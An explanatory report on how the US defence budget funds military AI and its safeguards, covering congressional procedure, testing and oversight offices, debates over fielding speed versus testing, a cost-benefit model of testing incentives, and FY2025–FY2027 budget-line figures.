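# Defence budgets and the funding of AI safeguards

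## How military AI is paid for and what counts as a safeguard

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick objects out of drone footage, sort intelligence reports, plan supply runs and steer uncrewed vehicles. Deployment spending covers building, buying, fielding and running these systems, including the computers they need. Safeguards are the work that checks, limits or watches the systems, such as testing, audits and monitoring, together with the staff who oversee that work. Public documents only partly show how much is spent on safeguards compared with deployment, and whether it is enough. Most of those documents come from the United States, so readers need to know the American budget procedure in particular, though the safeguards are much the same in any armed force.

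Since September 2025 the US Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of War, a secondary name authorised by executive order. Both names, and "the Pentagon", refer to the same department.

Suppose the US Army wants a small drone with a camera and an onboard program that recognises armoured vehicles. When the program finds one, it draws a box around the vehicle on a soldier's screen, and the soldier decides whether to strike.

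### One dollar's route through Congress

Funding for this drone starts with a request from the office that runs the drone programme. The Pentagon adds the request to the department's budget, and the President sends the whole budget to Congress. It is due on the first Monday in February but often arrives late. For fiscal year (FY) 2027, which runs from October 2026 to September 2027, the President sent an outline on 3 April 2026 and the department supplied the detailed tables on 21 April, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

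The next step is authorisation. The armed services committees of the House and the Senate hold hearings on the request and write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy and approves programmes and amounts. The act does not give permission to spend money, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA notes that the act has historically been a fairly reliable guide to what Congress goes on to fund.

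Appropriation gives permission to spend, and different committees handle it. The defence subcommittees of the House and Senate appropriations committees draft a yearly spending bill, both chambers pass the same text, and the President signs it. If the bill isn't law by the start of the fiscal year on 1 October, Congress can pass a stopgap called a continuing resolution. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on appropriations says this typically lets agencies keep spending at a set rate, such as the previous year's. Such a stopgap suits an existing drone programme better than one about to begin.

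The Army can only now sign a contract with the drone's maker or book a test range, a step officials call obligating the money. The government pays later, as the contractor does the work.

The sum can change at any of these stages. For FY2027 the department requested $840 million for the XM30, a new Army combat vehicle, but the House Appropriations Committee proposed $320 million because it considered the rest "early to need". A requested sum is therefore evidence of what the Pentagon wants, which may differ from what Congress allows in the enacted sum. Congress had passed neither the authorisation act nor the spending bill for FY2027 when the Congressional Research Service described the request in mid-2026.

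The request also combines discretionary and mandatory money. Congress votes on discretionary money in the yearly spending bills. Mandatory money needs a separate law, which for defence has lately meant a reconciliation law, passed under special budget rules. Of the $1.45 trillion that the Pentagon requested for FY2027, $350 billion is mandatory. According to a footnote in the Department of War's *Overview* (2026) of the budget, this part assumes that Congress will enact a later reconciliation bill, without which the money will not be available. This matters for AI because nearly all the funding requested for Drone Dominance, the department's initiative to buy and develop drones and defences against them, is mandatory.

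Jules Hurst III, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, defended the arrangement as a way to pay for one-time increases and to gain flexibility over when to commit the funds. But it provides less detail about the spending. For a normal spending bill, Congress publishes an explanation that ties the sums to individual budget lines. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress published none for the 2025 reconciliation law, which funded some broad purposes as well as specific weapons. This makes it harder to determine how much of that money went to testing.

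### What a budget line shows

Congress also divides defence money by what the department may do with it. Research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) money covers the drone's design, prototypes and trials. Procurement money buys the finished drones by the thousand. Operations and maintenance money pays for batteries, repairs and training.

The name RDT&E is misleading, because most of the money does not go to testing. In FY2025 the largest share, 37%, went to upgrading systems already fielded or about to enter production, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on RDT&E. The department sorts the work by codes from 6.1 (basic research) to 6.8 (software pilot programmes). Codes 6.1 to 6.3 cover science and technology, the early research for future systems. Code 6.6 covers management and support, including running test ranges.

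A budget line is a row in the tables that accompany the request, naming an activity and listing its funding by year. In RDT&E the usual unit is the "program element", which sits inside the account of one organisation, such as the Army or the Air Force. One row in the Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* covers the whole Operational Test and Evaluation account, which had $348.7 million in FY2025. For FY2026 the department requested $318.1 million in discretionary money and a further $98.0 million from reconciliation. The request is a cut if only discretionary money is counted, but a rise to $416.1 million if reconciliation money is included.

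That account is unusual because it has a whole line for a safeguard. Accounts are divided by organisation, and the lines within them mostly by weapon or technology. If the Army spends two million dollars testing the drone's recognition program, the sum will most likely appear in the drone's own line, together with the cost of the airframe and the camera. A safeguard may therefore be funded even if it has no line of its own, and a large line for a drone does not show that any of the money goes to safeguards.

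### The safeguards, applied to one drone

Developmental testing is testing by or for a system's builders while they are still making it. Engineers show the drone's software thousands of images whose contents they already know, and count the vehicles it misses and the tractors it marks as tanks. Then they fly the drone over a range at dusk, in rain, with tarpaulins over some of the targets, and compare the results with the specification. The programme manager writes the test strategy and normally pays for the testing from the drone's own RDT&E budget line. A camera in the field will meet more combinations of light, terrain and angle than anyone can stage, and the Pentagon's developmental testing office concedes in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

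Congress defined operational testing in law as a field test under realistic combat conditions to find out whether a weapon is effective and suitable. A weapon is effective if typical users can accomplish the mission with it in the expected environment, against the expected threat. Suitability covers reliability, maintenance, safety and transport. In the drone's test, ordinary soldiers would fly it instead of engineers, while an opposing unit hides its vehicles under nets and jams the radio link. The testers would check how often the drone breaks and whether tired soldiers start approving every box on the screen.

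The Army's Javelin anti-tank missile illustrates the case for this extra realism. In the 1990s the Army regarded the missile's technical test results as sufficient assurance, but independent overseers insisted that soldiers carry the missiles as far as they would in war before firing them. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) records that missiles carried this way failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed wiring harness, which the Army then redesigned. The programme usually pays for the trial, while the separate account for operational testing funds the overseers.

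Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find out how it fails. A red team might paint patterns on a truck so that the drone's program mistakes it for a tank, build plywood decoys, or slip mislabelled pictures into the training data. Unlike an ordinary test, which measures how often the drone is right under given conditions, red-teaming looks for the conditions under which it is wrong. Part of this work happens inside operational testing, where the Pentagon requires cybersecurity tests with representative users, software and networks, according to slides on the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023). Red-teaming has no account of its own, so the money tends to come from whichever programme or office wants the results.

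Auditors examine records and conduct more than the machine itself. For the drone programme, they would ask whether a test plan existed, whether anyone followed it, and what happened after a bad result. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, reviews documents, interviews officials, checks that the data are reliable enough to use, and sends the department a draft for comment. Congress funds GAO separately, so the cost of its audits does not appear in the defence budget.

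AI needs monitoring after fielding more than older weapons do. A drone's test results may no longer apply once the enemy brings in a new vehicle, snow falls, or the maker updates the software. A monitoring team would log each box the program draws, compare it with what was actually there, and have the authority to ground the fleet if the error rate climbs. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) explained in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022) that such monitoring is needed because nobody can test all operating conditions and many AI systems keep changing after delivery. GAO warned the same year that new data can harm a fielded system's performance, in a passage quoted in HS Today's *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions*. Money for monitoring is likely to come from operations and maintenance,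 or from the RDT&E code for upgrades. Operations and maintenance funding is easy to overlook because the usual summaries of weapons spending leave it out.

Explainability researchers look for methods that show people why an AI system produced an output. For the drone, a coloured overlay could mark the parts of the picture that led the program to its answer. If the colour falls on the churned mud behind the tank and not on the tank, the engineers learn that the program is relying on the mud, which a high test score had hidden. The Pentagon funds this mostly early research from codes 6.1 to 6.3, through the service laboratories and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The research may help many programmes or none, and a programme manager with a delivery date has little reason to pay for it.

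Whoever approves the drone for use will want all these results in one place, with an argument that connects them. This is called assurance, meaning structured evidence that a system is safe and effective enough for a stated use. The evidence has to fit that use, since showing that the drone can find tanks in a desert does not show that it can find them in a town.

### Who does the checking

The programme office comes first, but it has a conflict of interest because it is responsible for cost and schedule, and every extra test threatens both. Each armed service therefore has its own operational test agency, separate from the offices that buy weapons. The services also run developmental test organisations, such as the Air Force Test Center, which dates from 1951.

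In 1983 Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) because it had received reports that conflicts of interest among the people buying weapons were leading to inadequate tests and to new systems that performed poorly once troops had them. The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* says the Pentagon's leadership objected vehemently. The President appoints the director and the Senate confirms the choice. The director approves test plans for major weapons. Before the department decides on full-rate production, the director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress on whether the tests were adequate and what they showed.

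DOT&E does not run most tests, and it cannot stop a weapon. GAO stressed in 1997 that the office could lower the risk of inadequate testing but could not ensure that only proven systems went into full production. GAO's review of 13 weapons found that DOT&E's involvement made tests more realistic and more thorough. Service officials often disagreed, and considered the additional tests either unnecessary or unrealistic given their budgets. GAO had already taken a side in this dispute by testifying against an earlier plan to weaken the office, but cases like the Javelin are hard to dismiss. DOT&E still has the same role, but its staff is much smaller since the Secretary of Defense ordered cuts in 2025.

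The CDAO's job is more divided, since it promotes the adoption of AI across the department and also houses the Responsible AI Division, which helps the rest of the Pentagon apply the department's principles and set up a working council for that purpose. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the CDAO now belongs to the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The developmental testing office answers to the same under secretary. By contrast, Congress made DOT&E independent of the officials who run acquisition. GAO is outside the department, but it can only recommend changes, and the Pentagon can agree with a recommendation without carrying it out.

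### The principles and the tenets

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, on the advice of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers. AI should be responsible (people use judgement and remain accountable), equitable (the department works to minimise unintended bias), traceable (staff understand how a system works and can audit it), reliable (the department defines its uses and tests it for them) and governable (people can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways). The principles apply to office software as well as weapons.

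Principles of this breadth do not tell a programme manager what to do on Monday. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary of Defense reaffirmed them in a memo, Department of Defense (2021), and added six "Responsible AI tenets" for putting them into practice:

- governance, with clear oversight and accountability;
- warfighter trust, through training and a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring;
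- attention to risk throughout a product's life and purchase;
- requirements that include responsible AI from the start;
- cooperation with allies, industry and universities;
- a trained workforce.

The memo listed several of the safeguards by name and set deadlines for some first steps, such as naming members of the working council within 14 days. But it attached no money to any tenet and set no threshold that a system must pass before troops receive it.

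The document also has little legal weight. It is only a memo and "not a department instruction", as Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of the tenets in 2026, told NPR in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Czyz added that the department had signalled that its components should implement the tenets. The Pentagon uses instructions and manuals to set out what its staff must do. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), for example, assigns duties and procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manager of the drone programme could neglect the tenet on monitoring without breaching any instruction, unless some other rule required the same thing.

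## The arguments about speed, safety and money

Almost everyone in this debate wants armed forces to do some testing before they field AI. People disagree about how much armed forces lose by waiting for test results and who should produce those results, and some doubt that testing could ever make certain weapons acceptable. Most of the published argument is American, but any armed force with a well-equipped rival faces the same choices. Each position also depends on a factual claim that evidence from budgets, audits and combat records could support or weaken.

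### Delay as the greater danger

The Pentagon's leaders think the biggest risk in military AI is falling behind. This view became policy on 9 January 2026, when Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, in which moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research means how closely a system does what people intend.

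The strategy therefore requires new commercial models to reach troops within 30 days of their public release, and makes delivery at that pace a primary criterion for buying them. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, along with contracting, hiring and the security approval that software needs before it can run on a military network. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in statute. It can't waive operational testing of major weapons, which is required by statute, but it could waive much of the Pentagon's own AI policy, possibly including the 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled systems.

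Three days later, in *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, Hegseth repeated the comparison between slowness and imperfect alignment, and called barriers in testing "operational risks". He argued that a department that refuses to accept failure never fails and so never learns, whereas SpaceX learns from failure at every step. He said responsible AI would now mean truthful systems, used securely and within the law, which drops the 2020 principle that military AI should be equitable.

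The moral argument for speed is serious, because soldiers can die when a better drone is held up in review, just as they can when a drone is faulty. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told a House subcommittee in May that the military's safety depends directly on out-innovating its adversaries (*Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*, 2026). Owen West, who runs the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms, told the same hearing that in Ukraine rounds of improvement decide who is winning from month to month, and sometimes from week to week. He named testing as one of the barriers that delay delivery, according to Rev's transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*.

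Steckler (2026), an outsider, makes what may be the best case for moving quickly. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* points out that a major war would remove most political and bureaucratic obstacles, but perhaps too late. No substitutes yet exist for the Chinese parts needed to mass-produce autonomous drones, and troops would need new doctrine, training and supply chains, which an army cannot improvise in the first month of fighting.

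*Written Statement for the Record of Mr. Cameron Stanley* (Stanley, 2026), prepared by the head of the CDAO for the May hearing, is the fullest official account of what speed has achieved. It centres on Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, and on the Maven Smart System, a software platform that gathers intelligence and helps staff choose targets. Stanley credits the CDAO's systems with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets and with cutting targeting times from days to seconds. Maven has more than 50,000 users. The computing plans have three tiers, from national centres drawing more than 100 megawatts to portable units of up to one megawatt.

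Stanley's statement mentions testing only in passing, for example in a reference to trials of drone swarms, and does not describe a testing budget. The money may still exist, since a witness at such a hearing talks about priorities. But Stanley treats the war as proof that AI-enabled targeting works, so that the only remaining question is how to spread it. A count of strikes cannot show whether the targeting works, and Kane and Chaudhry (2026) observe in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications during the campaign were correct.

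The case for speed depends on how much of the delay comes from testing. Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, and report that a single security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months. But that authorisation covers the risk a program poses to the network it runs on, not whether the program can tell a tank from a tractor. The Pentagon also missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, six months after creating a board to remove obstacles to them. Kane and Chaudhry blame shortages of engineers, computing, usable data and evaluation capacity, as well as slow authorisations. If they are right, cutting tests would save little time.

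Hegseth's theory of learning depends on failures being noticed. SpaceX learns from a failed rocket because everyone can see it explode and engineers have the sensor data. A drone that marks the wrong vehicle leaves no such evidence unless a monitoring team checks its output. An armed force that wants to test less before fielding must therefore fund more monitoring afterwards.

### Checking as a condition of adoption

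Kane and Chaudhry want fast adoption too, but think the Pentagon is going about it the wrong way. They argue that operators use only AI they trust, and that commanders field only systems that have passed tests they trust. An opinion piece in Stars and Stripes (2025) warns that people who distrust a tool will work around it, and calls for red teams to find failures before they happen in combat. Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise testing rather than eliminate it, and expects trust to determine how widely troops use AI.

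In 2023 the National Academies concluded that the US Air Force could not successfully bring AI into its systems without significantly better testing, and called earlier testing "notoriously under-resourced". GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) records that the Pentagon itself identified modernised testing as a crucial part of getting weapons to troops faster. This seems to conflict with a strategy that lists testing as a blocker, though an official could hold both views by objecting only to old-fashioned tests.

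The other half of this position is that faults cost less to fix when testers find them early. If the Army's drone mistakes tractors for tanks during developmental testing, engineers collect more pictures of tractors and retrain the program. If the same fault appears once ten thousand drones are with the troops, the Army has to ground the fleet, and a farmer may be killed.

*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) recounts the real example of the Army's augmented-reality headset. Microsoft won a contract worth up to $22 billion in 2021. A year later the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had not defined basic measures for testing whether soldiers would be comfortable wearing the device. By 2023 the programme had cost around $1.5 billion, and a congressman revealed that most of the soldiers had reported at least one physical impairment. Anduril, a maker of autonomous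 weapons, took over as lead contractor in 2025. An early trial with a few dozen soldiers would have cost a tiny fraction of the $1.5 billion. This one failure cannot show how often early testing saves more than it costs, because programmes where testing found nothing don't make the news.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares AI to aircraft in *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, arguing that no military would field a fighter jet without rigorous flight testing. Testing AI probably costs more than this comparison suggests. A fighter stays much the same for years after its flight tests, while the large commercial models that the Pentagon now buys change every few months. If each new version needs checking again, testing becomes a running cost that rises with the pace of updates.

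The claim about trust is weaker, because people in a hierarchy will use a tool if their superiors count how often they use it. GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial chatbots and similar models, drew 1.4 million users in five months, but the officials who praised it at the May hearing did not attribute this to careful testing. One congressman had seen posters in the Pentagon urging staff to use AI. Under the January strategy, exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review, and data on usage and mission impact will largely decide which AI projects get money.

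Drafting a memo with an untested chatbot carries little risk, but a targeting cell may be more cautious about using one. Kane and Chaudhry also warn that fluent, precise recommendations can make operators defer to a machine too readily, which is known as automation bias. That warning weakens their own argument that testing speeds adoption. If operators trust too easily, poor testing will make adoption more dangerous without slowing it. Operators could also trust too much until the first notorious blunder and too little afterwards. The argument needs evidence that use rises and falls with test results. Without it, preventing harm would still be a good reason to pay for testing, but speed would not.

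### Independent checks and the firms under scrutiny

Toh and Ayoub are more worried about power. In their report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute and advocacy group at New York University, they argue that the Pentagon is weakening the offices that could contradict vendors, while vendors gain a say in how their products are tested.

Kane and Chaudhry cite Hegseth's order of May 2025 as an example of neglect. It halved the staff of DOT&E, an office that oversees the testing of 268 weapons systems. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the cut "speaks for itself". Kane and Chaudhry see the same neglect in a presidential memorandum of June 2026, which made assurance one of its four pillars but did not assign the work to any office or direct any money to it.

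Scale AI supplies the Pentagon with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and the department also relied on it to develop a framework for testing them. Industry leaders have urged the department to let "more mature vendors" certify that they have tested their own software sufficiently. Toh and Ayoub compare this to the Federal Aviation Administration's reliance on Boeing to regulate itself, which experts believe contributed to two fatal crashes. A 2022 review by the Defense Innovation Unit found that contractors often left basic details of their algorithms off its responsible-AI worksheets, and that the Pentagon depended on vendors to monitor themselves. Vendors also often keep ownership of key parts of a system, so government testers may be unable to inspect them.

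Some firms also have people close to the decisions. In 2025 the Army commissioned four executives, from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, as reserve lieutenant colonels to help guide its AI strategy, though the Army says they will not be involved in its contracts. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, spent $4.4 million on lobbying in 2025, about twice its 2020 figure, and Anduril's spending roughly tripled to $1.7 million. Both spent much less than Lockheed Martin, the largest defence contractor, which spent $11.7 million. If Toh and Ayoub are right about the newer firms' influence, it must come mostly from the firms' expertise and from the widespread belief that AI decides wars.

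This shows that the firms have an interest and access, but not that any of them caused the cut at DOT&E, and Toh and Ayoub produce no document showing that they did. Total spending on testing may not have fallen even though DOT&E shrank, because programmes pay for most tests from their own budget lines. Vendors' tests also have some value, since a firm knows its product best and has future sales to lose. After crashes in military tests and a safety stand-down during a Navy exercise with drone boats, Anduril acknowledged the value of catching problems in controlled settings.

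Nobody else may be able to repeat a vendor's test. The strength of the complaint depends on whether independent testing per system has shrunk as the number of AI systems has grown, and on how far independent results differ from vendors' own when both are available. An auditor could measure both. If the results usually agree, the loss of independent testers matters much less than the Brennan Center fears.

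### Systems that no testing budget would justify

AI researchers and international organisations have long called for strict regulation of AI weapons that could act unpredictably or with little human control, as KJZZ notes. Some critics would ban certain systems altogether, however well their makers test them.

American policy does not forbid autonomous weapons. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires senior officials to review such a weapon before development and again before fielding, and to check that its design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever had to go through this review. Toh and Ayoub want Congress to specify what this standard requires and to ban the types of system that do not meet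 it.

One argument for banning AI weapons is that they are unpredictable. The laws of war ban weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, and a drone trained without images of half-collapsed clinics in poor light may misidentify one as a military post. Khlaaf argues from public evaluation results that the commercial models bought by the Pentagon would probably fall short of the usual defence thresholds for critical uses. This objection depends on whether current methods can certify such systems, so anyone who holds it should be willing to drop it if the methods become good enough.

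The other ground for objection is moral, and better engineering does not remove it. Toh and Ayoub argue that AI targeting turns people into data points and killing into a sterile procedure, so that soldiers feel the seriousness of killing less. A more accurate recognition program might make this worse by giving the operator fewer reasons to hesitate. The moral objection is much stronger where a person only presses a button than where a person weighs each strike, so evidence about which of these happens is still relevant.

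Defenders of the technology have replies to both. Stanley told the hearing that AI and humans each make mistakes on their own, and that the aim is to combine them. Steckler explains that autonomy appeals to militaries because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and an autonomous drone does not need that link. A country that renounces such weapons may still face enemies that use them. That is a strong practical reason to study the weapons and build defences, but it does not answer the moral objection.

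A ban on weapons would also leave out many uses of AI. The directive covers only weapon systems, so Representative Sara Jacobs asked what policy protects human responsibility when software like Maven proposes targets. Stanley pointed to rules on lethal force that predate AI. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use the model for fully autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, Kane and Chaudhry report. Under the January strategy, officials must write permission for "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

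This position implies that spending on testing can achieve only so much. Testers are still needed to find out which side of the line a given system falls on.

### Why safeguards can lag even when everyone wants them

Even if everyone in the Army's drone programme wants a safe drone, the programme may spend too little on testing, because it pays for the tests but bears only part of the damage from a failure. Suppose it can buy rounds of testing at $2 million each. Without testing, there is a 20% chance of a serious failure in the field, and each round finds enough faults to halve the remaining chance. A serious failure does $100 million of damage. The programme bears $30 million of that, in repairs and lost orders, and the other $70 million falls on soldiers, civilians and other units.

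Expected loss is the chance of a failure multiplied by its cost. A sensible planner would try to keep down the sum of expected loss and spending on testing.

| Rounds of testing | Cost of testing ($m) | Chance of failure | Total for the programme ($m) | Total for everyone ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 10% | 5.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5% | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.5% | 6.75 | 8.5 |
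| 4 | 8 | 1.25% | 8.4 | 9.25 |

The programme does best by paying for one round of testing on the drone, because a second would cost it $2 million and reduce its own expected loss by only $1.5 million. Three rounds would be best for everyone together. The programme manager has therefore calculated correctly but bought only a third of that testing, which leaves a 10% chance of disaster instead of 2.5%.

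Real cases are harsher than the $70 million example. Toh and Ayoub note that civilian victims of American military action have little recourse and must rely on an ad hoc system of compensation, so the budget of the programme that caused their loss never covers most of it.

Other pressures push the manager from one round of testing towards none. Nobody sees the failures that testing prevents, so after some quiet years the manager may put the chance that an untested drone fails at 10% instead of 20%. The programme's total cost then appears to be $3 million with no testing and $3.5 million with one round. On that estimate the rational choice is to skip testing, even though earlier testing may be the reason those years were quiet.

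Managers are also accountable for delivery. Under the January strategy, the CDAO ranks AI projects by speed and impact and reports on them every month. The strategy has no comparable ranking for faults found. If each round of testing delays the drone by a month, and the manager dreads that delay as much as losing $1.5 million, the manager's best choice is again not to test, even if they use the correct odds.

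Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned in 2025 that rushing to field military AI before China could lead to inadequate testing, leaving faults to emerge in battle, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Chinese planners can use the same reasoning to justify rushing to beat the United States. If both sides skip a round of testing to save a month, neither gains a lead and both have worse weapons.

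The same arithmetic can also support Hegseth's position. Delay may harm soldiers who go without the drone, and the table leaves that out. If each month of delay is valued at $4 million, one round becomes the best choice for everyone, with a total cost of $16 million, and the manager who bought one round was right. Above $8 million a month, it is best not to test. An overseer who is blamed for failures but not for delay would test too much. At $4 million a month, this overseer would still insist on three rounds, bringing the total to $20.5 million, slightly worse than no testing. Hegseth's complaint about a risk-averse culture amounts to a claim that such overseers run the Pentagon.

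A rule that reserved a minimum share of spending for tests would help where managers are careless, but it would do harm where overseers are too cautious. Finding out which problem is more common requires knowing who bore the consequences of past failures and how many months testing added to programmes that turned out to be sound.

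## What the budget documents show

If programme managers have reasons to buy too little testing, the Pentagon's accounts should show some sign of it. The most useful public document is the R-1, the table of RDT&E lines that accompanies each American budget request. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), published in April, covers three years. The FY2025 figures are actual amounts. The FY2026 figures combine the yearly spending bill with the department's plan for using money from the 2025 reconciliation law. The FY2027 figures are a request for both discretionary and mandatory funding.

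The lines that matter most here are these, in millions of dollars:

| Line in the R-1 | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| All RDT&E | 143,346.0 | 210,385.0 | 343,688.9 |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | – | 225.9 | 54,599.7 |
| Operational Test and Evaluation account | 348.7 | 336.1 | 112.4 |
| Test and evaluation science and technology | 304.6 | 1,674.1 | 3,834.1 |
| Central test and evaluation investment | 803.8 | 807.5 | 1,153.8 |
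| Joint Mission Environment Test Capability | 192.3 | 439.7 | 234.7 |
| Development test and evaluation | 36.2 | 37.0 | 35.1 |
| Live-fire testing (new line) | – | – | 9.0 |
| Alpha-1 (CDAO) | 48.5 | 645.9 | 1,469.8 |

### Independent testers and autonomous weapons

The Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) to develop and field uncrewed systems in large numbers. The group had $225.9 million in FY2026, all of it from reconciliation. For FY2027 the department requested $54.6 billion, about 242 times as much, of which $1 billion is discretionary and $53.6 billion, or 98%, is mandatory.

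The Operational Test and Evaluation account, which pays for DOT&E, fell from $348.7 million in FY2025 to $336.1 million in FY2026. The department wants to cut it by two-thirds, to $112.4 million, in FY2027.

DOT&E's account was 0.24% of all RDT&E in FY2025 (348.7 ÷ 143,346) and 0.16% in FY2026 (336.1 ÷ 210,385), and would be 0.03% in FY2027 (112.4 ÷ 343,689). The FY2027 request includes about 21 cents for DOT&E for every $100 for DAWG (112.4 ÷ 54,600). In FY2026, DOT&E's account was one and a half times the size of DAWG's.

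The arithmetic is correct, but a critic of the Pentagon could easily overstate its significance. About half of the fall in DOT&E's share since FY2026 comes from the department's plan to increase total RDT&E by 63%. Even if DOT&E's account had stayed at $336.1 million, its share would have dropped to 0.10%. Much of the growth in RDT&E isn't research in the ordinary sense. The request includes $41.8 billion to strengthen the suppliers that weapons makers depend on. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) sets aside $24.3 billion of this for critical minerals, which DOT&E would not be expected to test.

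DAWG's FY2026 figure is misleadingly low because the department put another $1 billion of reconciliation money for uncrewed systems in a separate line that year. Adding that line to both years reduces the growth from 242-fold to about 44-fold. The $53.6 billion is also hard to compare with DOT&E's budget because it is a "multi-year investment", according to the overview, whereas Congress renews DOT&E's account every year.

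A good deal of the DAWG money is for things other than AI, too. The overview divides it as follows:

- $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems for use in the air, on land, and on and under the sea;
- $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones, including protection for more than 250 sites;
- $13.5 billion for logistics, such as leased sites and thousands of modular containers;
- $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", the software and controls that let machines work together;
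- $4.3 billion for personnel, exercises and upkeep.

The $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy is the funding closest to AI, and it includes some testing. The overview describes development and testing running in parallel while the software works with real systems, but it gives no separate amount for the tests.

These corrections change the ratio a great deal:

| Basis of comparison | Autonomy money ($m) | DOT&E's account ($m) | DOT&E per $100 of autonomy |
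|---|---|---|---|
| FY2026, DAWG alone | 225.9 | 336.1 | $148.80 |
| FY2026, DAWG and the separate uncrewed systems line | 1,237.9 | 336.1 | $27.15 |
| FY2027, whole DAWG request | 54,599.7 | 112.4 | $0.21 |
| FY2027, mandatory part spread over five years | 11,719.9 | 112.4 | $0.96 |
| FY2027, discretionary part only | 1,000.0 | 112.4 | $11.24 |

The five-year spread is only an illustration, because the overview does not give a number of years. The ratio still falls in every version of the calculation. The smallest fall, from $27 to $11, assumes that Congress approves none of the mandatory funding.

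### What DOT&E would lose

The cut falls unevenly across DOT&E's work. The main line, which pays for overseeing operational tests, would fall from $151.5 million to $101.4 million. Live-fire testing would fall from $108.1 million to $11.0 million. The line for test activities and analyses, which had $76.5 million in FY2026, would end.

Live-fire testing accounts for 43% of the cut. Engineers shoot at vehicles and aircraft to find out whether the crew would survive, and fire munitions at targets to see what they destroy. These tests reveal little about whether a drone's recognition program can tell a tank from a tractor, so the loss most relevant to AI is the $50 million from the main line, plus whatever part of the $76.5 million paid for analysing software.

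Some of the live-fire work is also moving elsewhere. The R-1 has a new $9.0 million live-fire line in the accounts of the Secretary's office. Another new line has $23.1 million for "weaponeering code", the software that estimates what a munition will do to a target. DOT&E's live-fire programme has sponsored such software in the past, so this may be a second transfer. If both lines are counted, the money falls from $336.1 million to $144.5 million, a cut of 57% instead of 67%. The R-1 gives only names and sums, so more of the work may have moved to other lines without being identifiable there.

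A transfer can matter even when no funding is cut. The yearly spending bill funds DOT&E's account for the "independent activities" of its director. If the money moves to another office's account, an official responsible for delivering a weapon may have more say over how testers use it.

The account's recent history also shows that mandatory money can be an unreliable way to fund a safeguard. For FY2026 the department requested $416.1 million, including money it expected from reconciliation. Congress gave DOT&E $18 million more than the discretionary request, but the department's plan for spending the reconciliation money includes nothing for this account. The account ended up $80 million below the combined request, and the requested increase for independent testing fell through within months.

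### The testing money that is growing

The Pentagon does want to spend far more on testing overall. Funding for test and evaluation science and technology, which pays for developing new ways to measure weapons, would rise from $1.67 billion to $3.83 billion. It was $0.30 billion in FY2025. Central test investment, which buys ranges and instruments that the armed services share, would rise from $0.81 billion to $1.15 billion.

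Some testing lines shrink or stay flat. Funding for the Joint Mission Environment Test Capability, a network that connects test sites so they can run trials together, drops from $439.7 million to $234.7 million because the FY2026 figure included a one-off $250 million from reconciliation. Funding for the developmental testing office stays at about $35 million.

Together with DOT&E's account, these lines and the new live-fire line come to $1.69 billion in FY2025, $3.29 billion in FY2026 and $5.38 billion in FY2027. That is 1.2% of all RDT&E in FY2025 and 1.6% in each of the next two years, so the most visible testing money would keep pace with a rapidly growing research budget. All of the FY2027 testing money is discretionary, so if Congress approved the whole discretionary request and none of the mandatory one, the share would rise to 2.5%.

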